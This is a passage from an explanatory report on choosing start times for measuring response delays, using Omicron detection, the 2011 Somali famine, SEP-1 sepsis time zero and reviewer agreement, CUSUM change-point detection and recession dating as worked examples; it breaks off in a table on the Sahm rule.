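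The intervals for 117 countries had a median length of 28 days. A quarter were shorter than 18 days and a quarter were longer than 44, so a single four-week window would fit many countries badly.

The start dates are still uncertain. In the 100 countries with more than one source of genetic evidence, the dates from different sources differed by a median of 16 days, more than half the length of a typical interval. In South Africa, laboratories later found Omicron in a sample collected 28 days before officials reported the first case, and the estimate from the virus's family tree was 11 days earlier still. A media alert on the day of that report would have had a delay of 39 days measured from the family-tree estimate, 28 days from the first sample and zero days from the report.

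Countries with more genetic sequencing had longer intervals, with a median of 29 days compared with 23 in other countries, probably because they found earlier evidence of the variant. The median in low-income countries was 16 days. Shen and colleagues warn that this short interval may mean these countries missed the variant's arrival, and that it doesn't show that media scanning is less useful there.

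Their method also places both ends of the interval too late, because the first sample usually comes after the variant arrives and reported cases lag behind infections. They doubt it would work well for Ebola, which causes few cases and has severe symptoms that doctors can notice quickly. But for a variant that spreads widely before anyone notices, the interval is probably a better reference than an official report or a fixed window, because it uses evidence from each country.

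### The Somali famine of 2011

Famines build up over months, and officials confirm them by formal declaration, so confirmation can come long after the first signal. In Somalia in 2011, the gap was most of a year. The famine and the food crisis around it caused an estimated 258,000 excess deaths between October 2010 and April 2012, just over half of them among children under five, according to ENN's *Mortality in Somalia during food insecurity and famine (2010-2012)*.

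The US-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) and the UN-managed Food Security and Nutrition Analysis Unit for Somalia (FSNAU) issued most of the warnings. *2011 famine in South Somalia*, by Nur, Busili and colleagues at FSNAU, lists them by date. The first came in August 2010, when FEWS NET described the likely effects of La Niña, a Pacific weather pattern that tends to bring drought to East Africa. That month, FSNAU also warned that recent gains from a good harvest could easily be reversed. On 26 November, it reported the early impact of poor rains. *A Dangerous Delay* (2012), by Oxfam and Save the Children, records that a FEWS NET alert on 15 March 2011 predicted "localized famine conditions" in southern Somalia in the worst case.

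Confirmation came on 20 July, when the UN declared famine in two areas of southern Somalia. It added three more on 3 August and the Bay region on 5 September.

The table uses 31 July 2011 as the response date because Oxfam and Save the Children date the full revision of the UN's funding appeal to the end of that month. The source gives no day for the August warnings, so the first row shows a range.

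| Start of the clock | Date | Days to the declaration | Days to the revised appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecasts of drought | August 2010 | 323–353 | 334–364 |
| First report of poor rains having an effect | 26 November 2010 | 236 | 247 |
| Warning of possible famine | 15 March 2011 | 127 | 138 |
| Famine declaration | 20 July 2011 | 0 | 11 |

The aid system took about 11 months to respond by the longest count and 11 days by the shortest. Seal and Bailey (2013) give the short figure some support in *The 2011 Famine in Somalia*, a review in a medical journal. They agree that agencies responded rapidly once the UN had declared famine, but point out that by then it was, by definition, too late.

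The standard of proof for famine delays confirmation. To classify an area as in famine, analysts look for acute malnutrition above 30%, more than two deaths per 10,000 people per day, and an extreme lack of food. In a population of one million, that death rate is 200 deaths a day. Nur and colleagues put the usual rate in southern Somalia at 0.7 per 10,000, or 70 deaths a day, so a clock that starts at confirmation cannot start there until deaths have nearly tripled.

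In practice it started even later, because somebody had to measure the deaths first. Surveys in July 2011 found death rates of 4.29 and 6.12 in two groups in Lower Shabelle, two to three times the threshold, so the area had probably crossed the threshold earlier. LSHTM's *Somalia famine worst in past 25 years* puts the peak at about 30,000 excess deaths a month between May and August. At that rate, roughly 80,000 people died between the start of May and the declaration.

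None of this settles which warning should count as the first signal. The August alerts were forecasts that depended on how severe La Niña turned out to be. If a signal has to be an observation of the hazard itself, the report of 26 November is a better choice. Malnutrition figures from August 2010 are earlier, but rates that high had not been a reliable sign of famine. Oxfam and Save the Children cite a median rate of 16% in southern Somalia that month, above the 15% emergency threshold. Nur and colleagues describe malnutrition there as worrying from 2007 onwards.

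The response date is uncertain too. Many agencies had begun small-scale work by December 2010. If that work counts as the response, it began about seven months before the confirmation, so a clock started at confirmation gives a negative delay. Expansion after the declaration was uneven. Nutrition programmes treated about 9,000 severely malnourished children a month in August 2011, up from 7,500 early in the year, while an estimated 190,000 children needed treatment.

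Measuring from the first signal gives a delay of nearly a year, but it doesn't show how much of that time was lost to doubt. Oxfam and Save the Children blame doubt for much of the delay. They argue that decision makers wanted hard data before spending money, and that the UN based its November 2010 appeal on assessments from September, before the rains had failed. Both charities took part in the response and admit that they were slow too. They made the crisis an organisation-wide priority only at the end of June and in early July.

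Seal and Bailey put more weight on war and politics. The UN's World Food Programme had left southern and central Somalia in January 2010 after attacks on its staff and claims that armed groups were taking its food. Al-Shabaab, the armed group that controlled much of the area, then banned the agency. Aid workers feared prosecution under US anti-terrorism law, and funding for the area fell by half between 2008 and 2011.

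The timing of the response suggests that lack of proof still mattered. Donors gave less to the Somalia appeal in the first half of 2011 than in any of the three previous years, then sharply increased their funding once the UN declared famine on 20 July. The declaration could not have improved access, since Al-Shabaab still controlled much of the area and banned 16 more agencies in November. It does seem to have prompted the extra funding, although heavy media coverage began at around the same time and may also have contributed.

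Dating a crisis by its official declaration can also introduce political bias. Oxfam and Save the Children report that the president of Puntland, an autonomous region of Somalia, declared a drought emergency in November 2010, while the Kenyan government waited until 30 May 2011. Part of the difference may reflect local conditions, but they note that governments often see a declaration as a sign of weakness. If the clock starts at the declaration, a government that delays it for political reasons will look quicker to respond than one that acknowledges its problems early.

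Oxfam and Save the Children propose agreed triggers for different actions as a crisis develops, starting with advocacy, then support for people's livelihoods, then food and nutrition aid. Seal and Bailey likewise suggest funds that pay out automatically at an agreed level of warning. Some AI developers similarly apply stronger safeguards to a model as a precaution, before tests have shown whether it needs them.

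With triggers like these, evaluators could time each action from the warning that called for it. The alert of 15 March came with advice to begin large-scale planning immediately, so it is a fair starting point for measuring how long planning took. Timing the delivery of emergency food from that date would be harsher, and timing it from a weather forecast the previous August would be harsher still. For Somalia, the March date is probably the best single starting point for judging donors and agencies. By then the warning included famine as a possible outcome, and more than four months remained before the UN confirmed it.

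## Checking that two people would date the same onset alike

Two people applying the same rule to the same records may pick different times, whichever starting point their organisation chooses. US hospitals provide good evidence of how often this happens because they must report how promptly they treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that develops over hours. Nobody sees sepsis begin, so staff later work out a time zero from the notes, test results and vital signs in each patient's record.

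### The SEP-1 clock

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main US public health insurance programmes, introduced the SEP-1 measure in October 2015. Staff called abstractors review a sample of each hospital's sepsis cases. A case passes only if the hospital completed every required step on time.

A patient has severe sepsis under SEP-1 once the record contains three things within six hours of each other:

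- a note of a suspected or confirmed infection
- at least two signs of inflammation, such as an abnormal temperature, a heart rate above 90 or a breathing rate above 20
- at least one new sign of organ dysfunction, such as low blood pressure or a blood lactate level above 2

Time zero is the moment when the last of the three criteria is met. A clinician's note that the patient has severe sepsis also starts the clock. The hospital then has three hours to measure lactate, take blood cultures and give antibiotics, and some patients must also get fluids.

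Septic shock, a more dangerous stage in which blood pressure stays low despite fluids or lactate rises very high, has its own clock. According to CHA's *Identifying Time Zero* (2019), a guidance sheet for hospitals, this clock starts if the patient meets the criteria for shock within six hours of severe sepsis, and the hospital has six hours to complete the extra steps.

Suppose a patient arrives at an emergency department at 07:45 and sees the triage nurse at 08:00. At 08:05 her heart rate is 110 and her breathing rate is 24. At 09:10 the laboratory reports a lactate level of 2.6, and the hospital's software sends an alert. At 09:20 a nurse writes that the patient may have a chest infection. A doctor writes the same at 10:30 and diagnoses sepsis at 11:00. The patient gets antibiotics at 12:45.

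An abstractor who finds the nurse's note sets time zero at 09:20, so the antibiotics came 3 hours 25 minutes later and the case fails. An abstractor who misses the note sets time zero at 10:30, which shortens the delay to 2 hours 15 minutes, and the case can pass.

### How often reviewers agree

*Variability in determining sepsis time zero and bundle compliance rates* (Rhee, Brown and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of this at three large teaching hospitals, in Boston, St Louis and Durham, North Carolina. The researchers drew 80 SEP-1 cases at random from the second half of 2016. At each hospital, the official abstractor and two clinicians with an hour's training in the rules independently reviewed that hospital's cases. The researchers counted reviewers as agreeing if their time zeros were within one minute of each other, then repeated the comparison with tolerances of one hour and three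 hours.

| Tolerance | All cases | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 29 of 80 (36%) | 15 of 29 (52%) | 8 of 21 (38%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |
| 1 hour | 47 of 80 (59%) | 20 of 29 (69%) | 12 of 21 (57%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| 3 hours | 54 of 80 (68%) | 24 of 29 (83%) | 12 of 21 (57%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |

Agreement to within one minute is a strict test when the hospital has three hours to give antibiotics, and some of the disagreement at that level has no practical effect. But in 26 of the 80 cases, the reviewers' times were more than three hours apart. Among the cases with any disagreement, the median gap between the clinicians' times and the official one was 40 minutes, and the largest was 11.6 days.

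Three people are less likely to all agree than two are. The two clinicians agreed with each other in 34 cases, and at least one of them agreed with the official abstractor in 56. Since all three agreed in 29 cases, it follows that exactly two agreed in another 32 and that all three chose different times in 19. On average, two reviewers agreed to the minute about half the time.

The disagreement also affected how many cases passed. The official abstractors passed 19 of the 80 cases (24%). Nine cases passed (11%) if we use the strictest clinician at each hospital, and 15 (19%) if we use the most lenient. The abstractors may have passed more because they were better at the task, and Rhee and colleagues accept that clinicians may be less adept at it. But the abstractors also work for the hospital that CMS is assessing, which may have made them more lenient, and the study can't separate the two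 explanations.

Rhee and colleagues measured agreement on passes and failures with kappa, a statistic that allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two reviewers each passed 15 cases in 100 at random, they would give the same verdict on 74.5% of cases, because both would fail most cases. Reviewers who agreed on 82% would have a kappa of only 0.29. In the study, kappa was 0.39 for all three reviewers and 0.28 for the two clinicians. The researchers class both values as poor. Some of the disagreement may be about whether staff completed particular steps, which the study did not measure separately.

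Reviewers have to decide whether a clinician suspected an infection and whether a patient's organ problem is new or chronic. They may also have to search dozens of notes, some copied from earlier ones, for the first mention of infection. These tasks are harder when a patient develops sepsis after several days in hospital. All three reviewers agreed in 25 of 55 cases that began in the emergency department or on the day of admission, but in only 4 of 25 that began later.

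Even the written criteria can differ. CHA's sheet counts a temperature above 38°C as a sign of inflammation, while the criteria that Rhee and colleagues used start at 38.3°C. A patient whose only abnormal signs are a temperature of 38.2°C and a heart rate of 95 meets the requirement for two signs on CHA's list but not on theirs.

A larger study found much better agreement on the time itself. *Inter-rater Agreement for Abstraction of the Early Management Bundle, Severe Sepsis/Septic Shock* (2018) covers 580 cases from one health system, each reviewed by a local abstractor and then a lead abstractor. The two agreed on every element in 391 cases (67%). They disagreed most often on the time of severe sepsis, but did so in only 60 cases (about 10%).

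Differences in method probably explain part of the gap between the studies. The health system compared two trained abstractors, while the other study compared an abstractor and two clinicians with an hour's training. The health system's lead abstractor also reviewed second, and could have been influenced by the local answers if they were visible. In that case, 10% would understate how often two people working independently would disagree.

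The lead abstractor's review changed the hospitals' monthly pass rates by an average of only 1%, but the individual changes ranged from a 49% fall to a 40% rise. Errors that cancel out across a health system can still make one hospital look much better or worse than another. A typical hospital contributed only 63 cases over four months, or about 16 a month, so a few different verdicts could change its pass rate substantially.

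Both studies used cases from 2016, and CMS has revised the rules repeatedly since then. Agreement may have improved as abstractors gained experience, but neither study can show whether it did.

### Other places to start the clock

SEP-1's time zero is one of several in use. The table applies the main alternatives to the hypothetical patient who got antibiotics at 12:45.

| Start of the clock | Time | Delay to antibiotics | Within 3 hours? |
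|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 07:45 | 5 h 0 min | No |
| Triage | 08:00 | 4 h 45 min | No |
| First abnormal vital signs | 08:05 | 4 h 40 min | No |
| Software alert | 09:10 | 3 h 35 min | No |
| SEP-1, from the nurse's note | 09:20 | 3 h 25 min | No |
| SEP-1, from the doctor's note | 10:30 | 2 h 15 min | Yes |
| Doctor's recognition of sepsis | 11:00 | 1 h 45 min | Yes |

The main advantage of starting the clock at arrival or triage is that staff routinely record the time, so two abstractors should nearly always agree on it. Starting there also counts the time staff take to recognise sepsis, which a hospital may most need to shorten. A clock that starts at recognition leaves that time out, as counting from laboratory confirmation did in the anthrax example.

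In 2018 the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, an international effort to improve sepsis care, set time zero for emergency patients at triage, with one hour to begin treatment. For patients elsewhere, time zero was the earliest record consistent with all the elements of sepsis. Ko, Choi and colleagues (2021) report in *Impact of 1-Hour Bundle Achievement in Septic Shock* that the campaign changed time zero to the recognition of shock in October 2019.

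Ko and colleagues' data help explain why triage was a difficult start for a one-hour limit. Among 1,612 patients with septic shock in Korean emergency departments, the median time from arrival to recognition was 87 minutes. They defined recognition as the point when blood pressure stayed low despite fluids, so more than half the patients met the definition over an hour after arrival. Staff could have suspected sepsis earlier in many of these cases, but they couldn't have known that the patient had this form of shock.

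Starting the clock early can also lead to unnecessary treatment. In 2002, CMS began measuring whether hospitals gave antibiotics to pneumonia patients within four hours of arrival. Clinicians often could not tell in that time whether a patient had bacterial pneumonia, so they gave antibiotics to more people who didn't need them. Deaths from pneumonia did not fall, and there were more infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that often causes severe diarrhoea after antibiotic use.

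Hospital arrival is also a poor starting point for people who become ill in hospital. A patient admitted for surgery who develops sepsis five days later would have a measured delay of at least five days. *Reducing mortality in severe sepsis* (Cardoso, Carneiro and colleagues, 2010), a study of Portuguese intensive care units, counted from hospital arrival and therefore included only patients who already had severe sepsis when they entered intensive care. Such a limit would matter a great deal in the SEP-1 data, since 25 of the 80 cases that Rhee and colleagues studied began after the day of admission.

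The Portuguese results also show how much the choice of starting point can matter. Among 778 patients, 52% received antibiotics within an hour of diagnosis, but the median time from hospital admission to antibiotics was five hours. A hospital could use the first figure to report prompt treatment and the second to argue for faster diagnosis.

Software alerts are as easy to time as arrivals, but their timing depends on the software's settings. If the hospital in the example adjusted its software to send the alert at 08:05, the measured delay would grow by 65 minutes even if the patient got antibiotics at the same time as before. If the clock starts at recognition instead, the time of the doctor's note is easy to find, but doctors may write down a diagnosis long after they begin to suspect it.

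### Different clocks in one pooled result

Researchers who combine studies have to work with the start times the original teams chose. Kim, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, combined 22 studies of whether alerts improve care. Nine studies started the clock at admission to the emergency department, six at triage and two at the first set of vital signs. Four each used a different start: the alert, the recognition of sepsis, the earliest note in the record consistent with severe sepsis, or the time when the patient met set criteria. One did not state when its clock started.

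Seventeen of the studies contributed to the pooled result for time to antibiotics. They include eight that counted from admission, five from triage and two from first vital signs, so their starting points are more alike than those in the full list. The studies that counted from the alert, the recognition of sepsis or the earliest note are not among the 17.

Alerts were associated with earlier antibiotics, with a standardised mean difference of −0.34. This is the difference in average delay divided by the standard deviation of delays between patients. It corresponds to antibiotics about 20 minutes earlier if the standard deviation is one hour, or about an hour earlier if it is three hours.

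The choice of clock can change this figure even when the time saved is the same. Suppose an alert saves every patient 30 minutes. If delays counted from recognition have a standard deviation of one hour, dividing by it gives −0.5. The same patients' delays would probably vary more if counted from arrival, because some are obviously ill at the door and others deteriorate slowly. If the standard deviation is then two hours, the result is −0.25.

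The shorter delay in the pooled result probably still reflects faster treatment, because most studies used the same clock for patients treated with and without alerts, and the result held when Kim and colleagues kept only the studies with a low risk of bias. But the clock also affects the share of patients treated within a time limit. For antibiotics, Kim and colleagues estimate that about 88% of the variation between studies in this outcome is due to something other than chance. Differences in time zero probably contribute, along with differences in patients, alerts and time limits.

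### The dispute over SEP-1

The main US society of infectious-disease specialists, backed by five other medical societies, has criticised SEP-1's time zero as complex, subjective and unsupported by evidence. An abstractor can take several hours to find time zero in a single record. The societies also know of no high-quality studies showing that immediate antibiotics help patients whose only sign of organ dysfunction is, for example, a slightly raised lactate level.

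They object in particular to starting the clock when a clinician writes that a patient may have severe sepsis. Many other conditions look like sepsis, and up to 40% of patients who begin treatment for it turn out to have a low probability of bacterial infection. A doctor who records every possibility may start a three-hour clock for a patient who doesn't have sepsis. The doctor can then give unnecessary antibiotics, or make the record less useful to everybody by no longer writing down the suspicion.

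The societies proposed restricting SEP-1 to septic shock, where the evidence for treating quickly is stronger. They cited data on 35,000 patients in Northern California showing that each hour's delay in giving antibiotics was associated with a rise in the death rate of 1.8 percentage points for septic shock and 0.4 for severe sepsis. Their version would no longer require signs of inflammation, only a suspected infection and objective evidence of shock. Antibiotics would be due within one hour.

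Shock was left with several possible time zeros, including repeated low blood pressure readings, a very high lactate level, low pressure after one or two litres of fluid, and the start of vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. The start of vasopressors would probably produce the best agreement between abstractors, since hospital computers already record it, but it comes late. If a patient's blood pressure falls at 10:00, vasopressors start at 11:30 and antibiotics follow at 12:00, the measured delay is 30 minutes instead of two hours, and a hospital that was slow to give both drugs would still pass.

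The societies also suggested that hospitals report the time from ordering an antibiotic to giving it. Two people would rarely disagree about when either happened. The measure doesn't include the time taken to diagnose the patient, but it would show whether the pharmacy or the ward was slow.

The same six societies have since asked CMS to retire SEP-1 and focus on patient outcomes, according to an article by Brooks. They praise CMS for developing a measure of deaths within 30 days among patients who arrive at hospital with sepsis. Calculating a death rate doesn't require a time zero for treatment, but hospitals still have to agree on who had sepsis. The draft measure uses signs of inflammation to identify those patients, so some of the same judgements may remain.

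Sepsis Alliance, a patient charity, supports the new measures but wants SEP-1 to continue alongside them. Its argument relies on a long-established division of health-care quality into structure, process and outcomes. The new measures cover structure (a hospital's sepsis programme) and outcomes, while SEP-1 covers process, meaning what staff did for each patient. This is a good argument for measuring process in some way, because a hospital can't tell from a high death rate alone which step went wrong. The case for keeping the present time zero is weaker, since a process measure could start from a simpler one.

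Evidence that SEP-1 saves lives is also disputed. In the Korean registry, patients with septic shock who received the full set of treatments within three hours of recognition had about 40% lower odds of dying in hospital, after adjustment for other differences. But Rhee, Train and colleagues (2025, *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes*) studied 590 patients at four US hospitals and found that an apparently similar benefit disappeared after they adjusted for how ill the patients were and how hard their cases were to diagnose and treat. Patients whose care failed SEP-1 were less likely to have a fever and more likely to be confused or to have another acute illness. Sepsis is harder to spot in such patients, so a hospital's low pass rate may partly reflect its mix of patients.

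SEP-1 remains in use, and a notice for Quality Reporting Center's *SEP-1 Webinar* (2026) announced May 2026 training on version 5.18a for hospitals in two CMS programmes. Under the reporting programme, hospitals that fail to submit the required data lose a quarter of their annual payment increase, according to a CMS fact sheet (2026). CMS has also been moving SEP-1 into the other programme, which ties payment to results, so disagreement over time zero can now affect a hospital's income as well as its reputation. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* reports an average hospital pass rate of about 49%.

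In August 2026, eight medical societies published new advice for hospitals on sepsis, which Guideline Central's *Summary of Recommended Hospital Strategies to Improve Sepsis Outcomes* (2026) describes as a complement to existing measures and guidelines. The advice includes a target of less than one hour from recognizing septic shock to giving the first antibiotic, according to a separate Guideline Central page (2026). The infectious-disease specialists' society, which convened the panel, had earlier rejected recognition as time zero for SEP-1 because it is subjective. The two positions are compatible because a hospital can use a rough start time to improve its own work, but a national measure that affects payment needs one that different hospitals will apply alike.

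### Testing a start rule before using it

The sepsis studies suggest a simple test for any rule that dates the onset of a gradual hazard. Several people should date the same sample of events independently, and whoever runs the measure should publish how much their dates differed.

The sample should include hard cases. If Rhee and colleagues had studied only patients whose sepsis began in the emergency department or on the day of admission, they would have reported 45% agreement instead of 36%. The sample also needs to be large enough. At 36% agreement, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way with 80 cases and about 21 with 20 cases.

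The reviewers should be the kind of people who will apply the rule, and each should work from the original records without seeing anyone else's answer. The organisers should set the tolerance in advance and relate it to the limit. A tolerance of one hour is reasonable for a three-hour limit, while a day might suit the seven-day detection limit in 7-1-7.

In this hypothetical example of what to publish, three officers date the emergence of the same five outbreaks, and the table gives the detection delay in days based on each officer's date.

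| Outbreak | Officer 1 | Officer 2 | Officer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| C | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| D | 12 | 12 | 15 |
| E | 5 | 7 | 21 |
| Median | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Within 7 days | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The officers agree within a day on only one outbreak, and the share that meets the limit ranges from 20% to 80% depending on whose dates are used. Outbreak D misses the limit on any of their dates, so their disagreement about it doesn't affect the share. The other three disagreements do, and should be examined. In outbreak E, for instance, officer 3 may have found an early patient in a clinic register that the others didn't check, so the rule should state which registers to search.

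Readers could not see any of this from a published median delay of seven days alone. Publishing the range of medians and pass rates beside it would let them see whether a difference between two districts is larger than the difference that arises when two officers date the same outbreaks.

Some organisations instead send every case to one expert reviewer, as the health system did with its 580 sepsis cases. This makes results more consistent, but one person's habits can hide an ambiguity in the rule, and the results may shift when that person leaves. A second expert dating a sample of the cases would reveal the problem.

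Reviewers can agree on a start date that is wrong. For example, they may all agree on when a patient arrived at hospital, even if the sepsis began two days earlier at home or three days later on a ward. A rule therefore needs a sensible link to the start of the hazard as well as evidence that people apply it alike. If the test leads the organisers to reword the rule, they should repeat the test with new cases, because reviewers who have discussed the old ones will already know the expected answers.

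## Dating the start of a trend that has no first case

A formula can date the onset of a trend that has no first case, using only a regular series of measurements such as weekly case counts or monthly unemployment. Two people who enter the same numbers and settings will get the same date, which avoids the disagreements that sepsis abstractors had. But somebody still has to choose the formula and its settings, and for a slow rise that choice can triple the measured delay.

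### Counting from a moment of change

Statisticians call this problem change-point detection. In their model, readings vary around a stable average, the baseline, until that average shifts at the change point. An observer who sees only the readings has to detect the shift quickly without raising an alarm at every ordinary fluctuation.

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a rule that people still use. It keeps a running total of how far the readings have exceeded the baseline, and so it became known as the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. After each period t, the user updates the total S:

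S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − baseline − k)

Here x(t) is the newest reading and k is an allowance, the amount by which a reading can exceed the baseline without counting as evidence of a rise. The total, S, can't fall below zero, because otherwise a long run of low readings would offset a later rise and hide it. The alarm comes when S exceeds a limit, h.

A low limit gives earlier alarms but more false ones. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, explains how he formalised this trade-off in 1971. He measured false alarms by the average time until one occurs when nothing has changed, and detection by the average delay after the change point in the worst case. The user sets a minimum average time to a false alarm, then looks for the rule with the shortest worst-case delay. Lorden showed that Page's rule is close to the best possible when false alarms have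 to be rare. In 1986 Moustakides proved that it is the best possible if the user knows how the readings behave before and after the change.

Suppose the readings are measured in standard deviations of their usual variation and k is 0.5. With h at 5, a standard approximation for normally distributed readings gives a false alarm about every 940 periods on average, or 18 years of weekly data. Lowering h to 4 cuts that to about 340 periods, or six and a half years.

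This theory assumes that the change happens at a definite moment, so the delay has a clear start. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) calls it "extremely oversimplified" to assume that readings follow a single pattern before the change and another after it. Some work, such as *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (2021), allows the readings to keep shifting after the change but still counts the delay from a definite moment when the shifting began.

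### One rise, three delays

Suppose an indicator has a baseline of 0 and rises by 0.1 per period after period 0, reaching 0.5 in period 5 and 1 in period 10. The readings are again in units of their usual variation, but for now they contain no noise. The allowance k is 0.5 and the limit h is 5.

The running total stays at zero through period 5 because no reading has yet exceeded the allowance. Period 6 adds 0.1, period 7 adds 0.2, and so on.

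| Period | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Running total S | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

The alarm comes in period 15, which is 15 periods after the true start of the rise. The delay is 10 periods if measured from period 5, the last period when the CUSUM total was zero, a common estimate of the start. It is 5 periods if measured from period 10, when the reading reached a threshold of 1.

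If the reading had jumped to 1 in period 1 and stayed there, the last zero would have dated the start correctly. The total would have grown by 0.5 a period and set off the alarm in period 11, and the last zero would have been period 0, just before the jump. When the reading rises gradually, the estimate is late by the time the reading takes to exceed the allowance, so a slower rise makes the estimate later.

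The next table repeats the calculation for a faster and a slower rise, with the same settings.

| Rise per period | Delay from the true start | Delay from the last zero | Delay from the threshold of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 24 | 14 | 4 |

The slowest rise went unnoticed for longest, but it has the shortest delay if the clock starts at the threshold. By the time this rise reached 1, the running total had already collected more evidence than it had for the faster rises. Comparing hazards by the last column alone would suggest that the system copes slightly better with slow ones. Starting at the threshold may be fair for judging people, but it is a poor guide to how long a gradual hazard can grow unnoticed.

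### Noise and the start of a slope

The start of a slope is much harder to detect in noisy readings than a jump. Four periods after a jump of 1, the readings total 4 more than they would have without it, while the usual variation in a sum of four readings is 2. A slope of 0.1 per period takes 12 periods to stand out as clearly. The start of the slope is even harder to date. An analyst who dates the jump three periods late leaves three readings unexplained, each about 1 too high, but the same mistake with the slope leaves readings that are too high by only 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which nobody could tell from chance.

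Hušková, Neumeyer and Selk (2026), in *Analysis of gradual changes in nonparametric regression*, tested ways to estimate such a start. One use is finding the smallest dose of a medicine that produces a reaction. Their simplest method also adds up the readings. The total stays near zero before the start and climbs after it, and the estimate is roughly the point where the total rises above a small tolerance. They don't use the point where the total is lowest because noise creates low points at random, and in their simulations that choice often placed the start too early.

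In a simulation of 100 sets of 400 readings, the true start was at 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The median estimate was 0.47 for a steep slope and 0.68 for one a quarter as steep. If the scale covered 100 weeks, those estimates would be 7 and 28 weeks late. Part of the gap comes from the tolerance, which was half as large for the steep slope. But even with the same tolerance and no noise, the method would put the start at about 0.50 for the steep slope and 0.61 for the shallow one.

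The estimates are late because the curve has to move some distance before any method can detect the change. Hušková and colleagues corrected for this by simulating new data with a known start, measuring how late their method dated it, and subtracting that lag. The median for the shallow slope fell to 0.56, still 16 weeks late on the 100-week scale, and the corrected estimates varied more between datasets. An estimated start for a slow rise is therefore more likely to be too late than too early, and a delay counted from it will usually be too short.

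Collecting more data helps less in dating the start of a gradual trend than in dating a sudden jump. With the simplest method, halving the error in the estimated start date takes about 16 times as many readings over the same period if the trend is a straight slope, and about 64 times as many if it is a curve that starts out flat. For a jump, the usual methods need only about twice as many. A health ministry that went from weekly to twice-daily counts would have 14 times as many readings, but each would be noisier because it covered fewer cases.

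An alternative is to date when the rise became large enough to matter. *Multiscale detection of practically significant changes in a gradually varying time series* (2025) estimates the first time a series deviates from its benchmark by an amount the user chooses. Alert thresholds for endemic diseases work similarly. Dating the rise this way is the only option for trends that grow steadily, such as the length of tasks that AI models can complete, because they have no flat baseline to depart from.

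Noise alone can push a reading above a threshold. If readings are normally distributed around a baseline of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, about one in six will exceed a threshold of 1 by chance, so the first reading above it will often come before any real rise. Averaging several readings reduces these false crossings but also delays detection of a real rise.

### How economists date a recession

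US recessions have two kinds of start date, one that a committee chooses afterwards and one that a formula gives at the time. The committee belongs to the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation. It looks for the peak, the month when a range of economic indicators was at its highest before a significant decline, and counts the month after the peak as the recession's first.

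The committee announced on 1 December 2008 that the economy had peaked in December 2007. The indicators did not all agree. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement December 1, 2008* (2008) lists when each one peaked:

| Indicator | Peak |
|---|---|
| Employment, from a survey of households | November 2007 |
| Employment, from a survey of employers | December 2007 |
| Personal income excluding government transfers | December 2007 |
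| Industrial production | January 2008 |
| Manufacturing and trade sales | June 2008 |

Gross domestic product (GDP) did not give a clear date, because it fell slightly at the end of 2007 and then rose for two quarters. The committee regards the employer survey as the most reliable measure of employment, so it used the month indicated by that survey. Sales data would have put the start of the recession six months later.

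Someone who thinks of a recession as a shortage of jobs could reasonably date its start to May 2007, seven months before the official peak. According to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*, unemployment rose from a low of 4.4% that month to 5.0% by December. Unemployment can rise while the economy is still growing, if growth is slower than usual.

Even the pandemic recession, which was about as abrupt as recessions get, has two official start dates. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement June 8, 2020* (2020) puts the monthly peak in February 2020 and the quarterly peak in the last quarter of 2019. It explains that the quarterly date is earlier because the collapse in March was deep enough to pull the whole first quarter of 2020 below the quarter before it.

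The committee takes months to announce a peak because it waits until it is sure that the decline is deep enough to count as a recession even if activity starts to recover the next day. The NBER's table gives 4 to 12 months between peak and announcement for the six recessions since 1980, an average of 7.3. *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests* (Michaillat, 2025) gives 3 to 11 months for the same announcements, an average of 6.3, because Michaillat counts from the first month of the recession, one month later than the NBER does. Waiting helps keep the dates stable, and the committee has not changed a date it announced since it was created in 1978.

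### The Sahm rule

The economist Claudia Sahm designed a faster rule while she worked at the Federal Reserve, to trigger automatic payments to households early in a recession. The Sahm rule signals a recession when the three-month average of the unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest value in the previous 12 months. If the last three monthly rates are 4.0%, 4.2% and 4.4%, their average is 4.2%, so the rule triggers if the lowest three-month average in the previous 12 months was 3.7% or less.

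Brookings' *How will we know when a recession is coming?* explains that the average smooths out small jumps that could mislead policymakers. Smoothing also delays the trigger. If unemployment has been steady and then rises by 0.1 percentage points a month, the rule triggers in the sixth month instead of the fifth.

The baseline also moves, so the rule can miss a slow rise. If unemployment climbs by 0.04 points a month, the average is never more than 0.48 points above its low for the previous year. The rule would still not have triggered after five years, when unemployment had risen by 2.4 points. Unemployment usually rises much faster in US recessions, so this weakness has mattered little there. In Japan, the rule identified only 4 of 11 recessions, according to *Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data* (2026). Smaller or slower rises in Japanese unemployment may partly explain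 this.

Michaillat and Saez (2024), in *Has the Recession Started?*, found that the rule detected all nine US recessions between 1960 and 2022, on average 2.1 months after the official first month. The table compares their detection dates with the NBER's announcement dates for the recessions since 1980, and gives the delay from the first month in brackets.

| First month of the recession | Sahm rule triggers | NBER announces the peak |
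|---|---|---|
| February 1980 | February 1980 (0) | June 1980 (4) |
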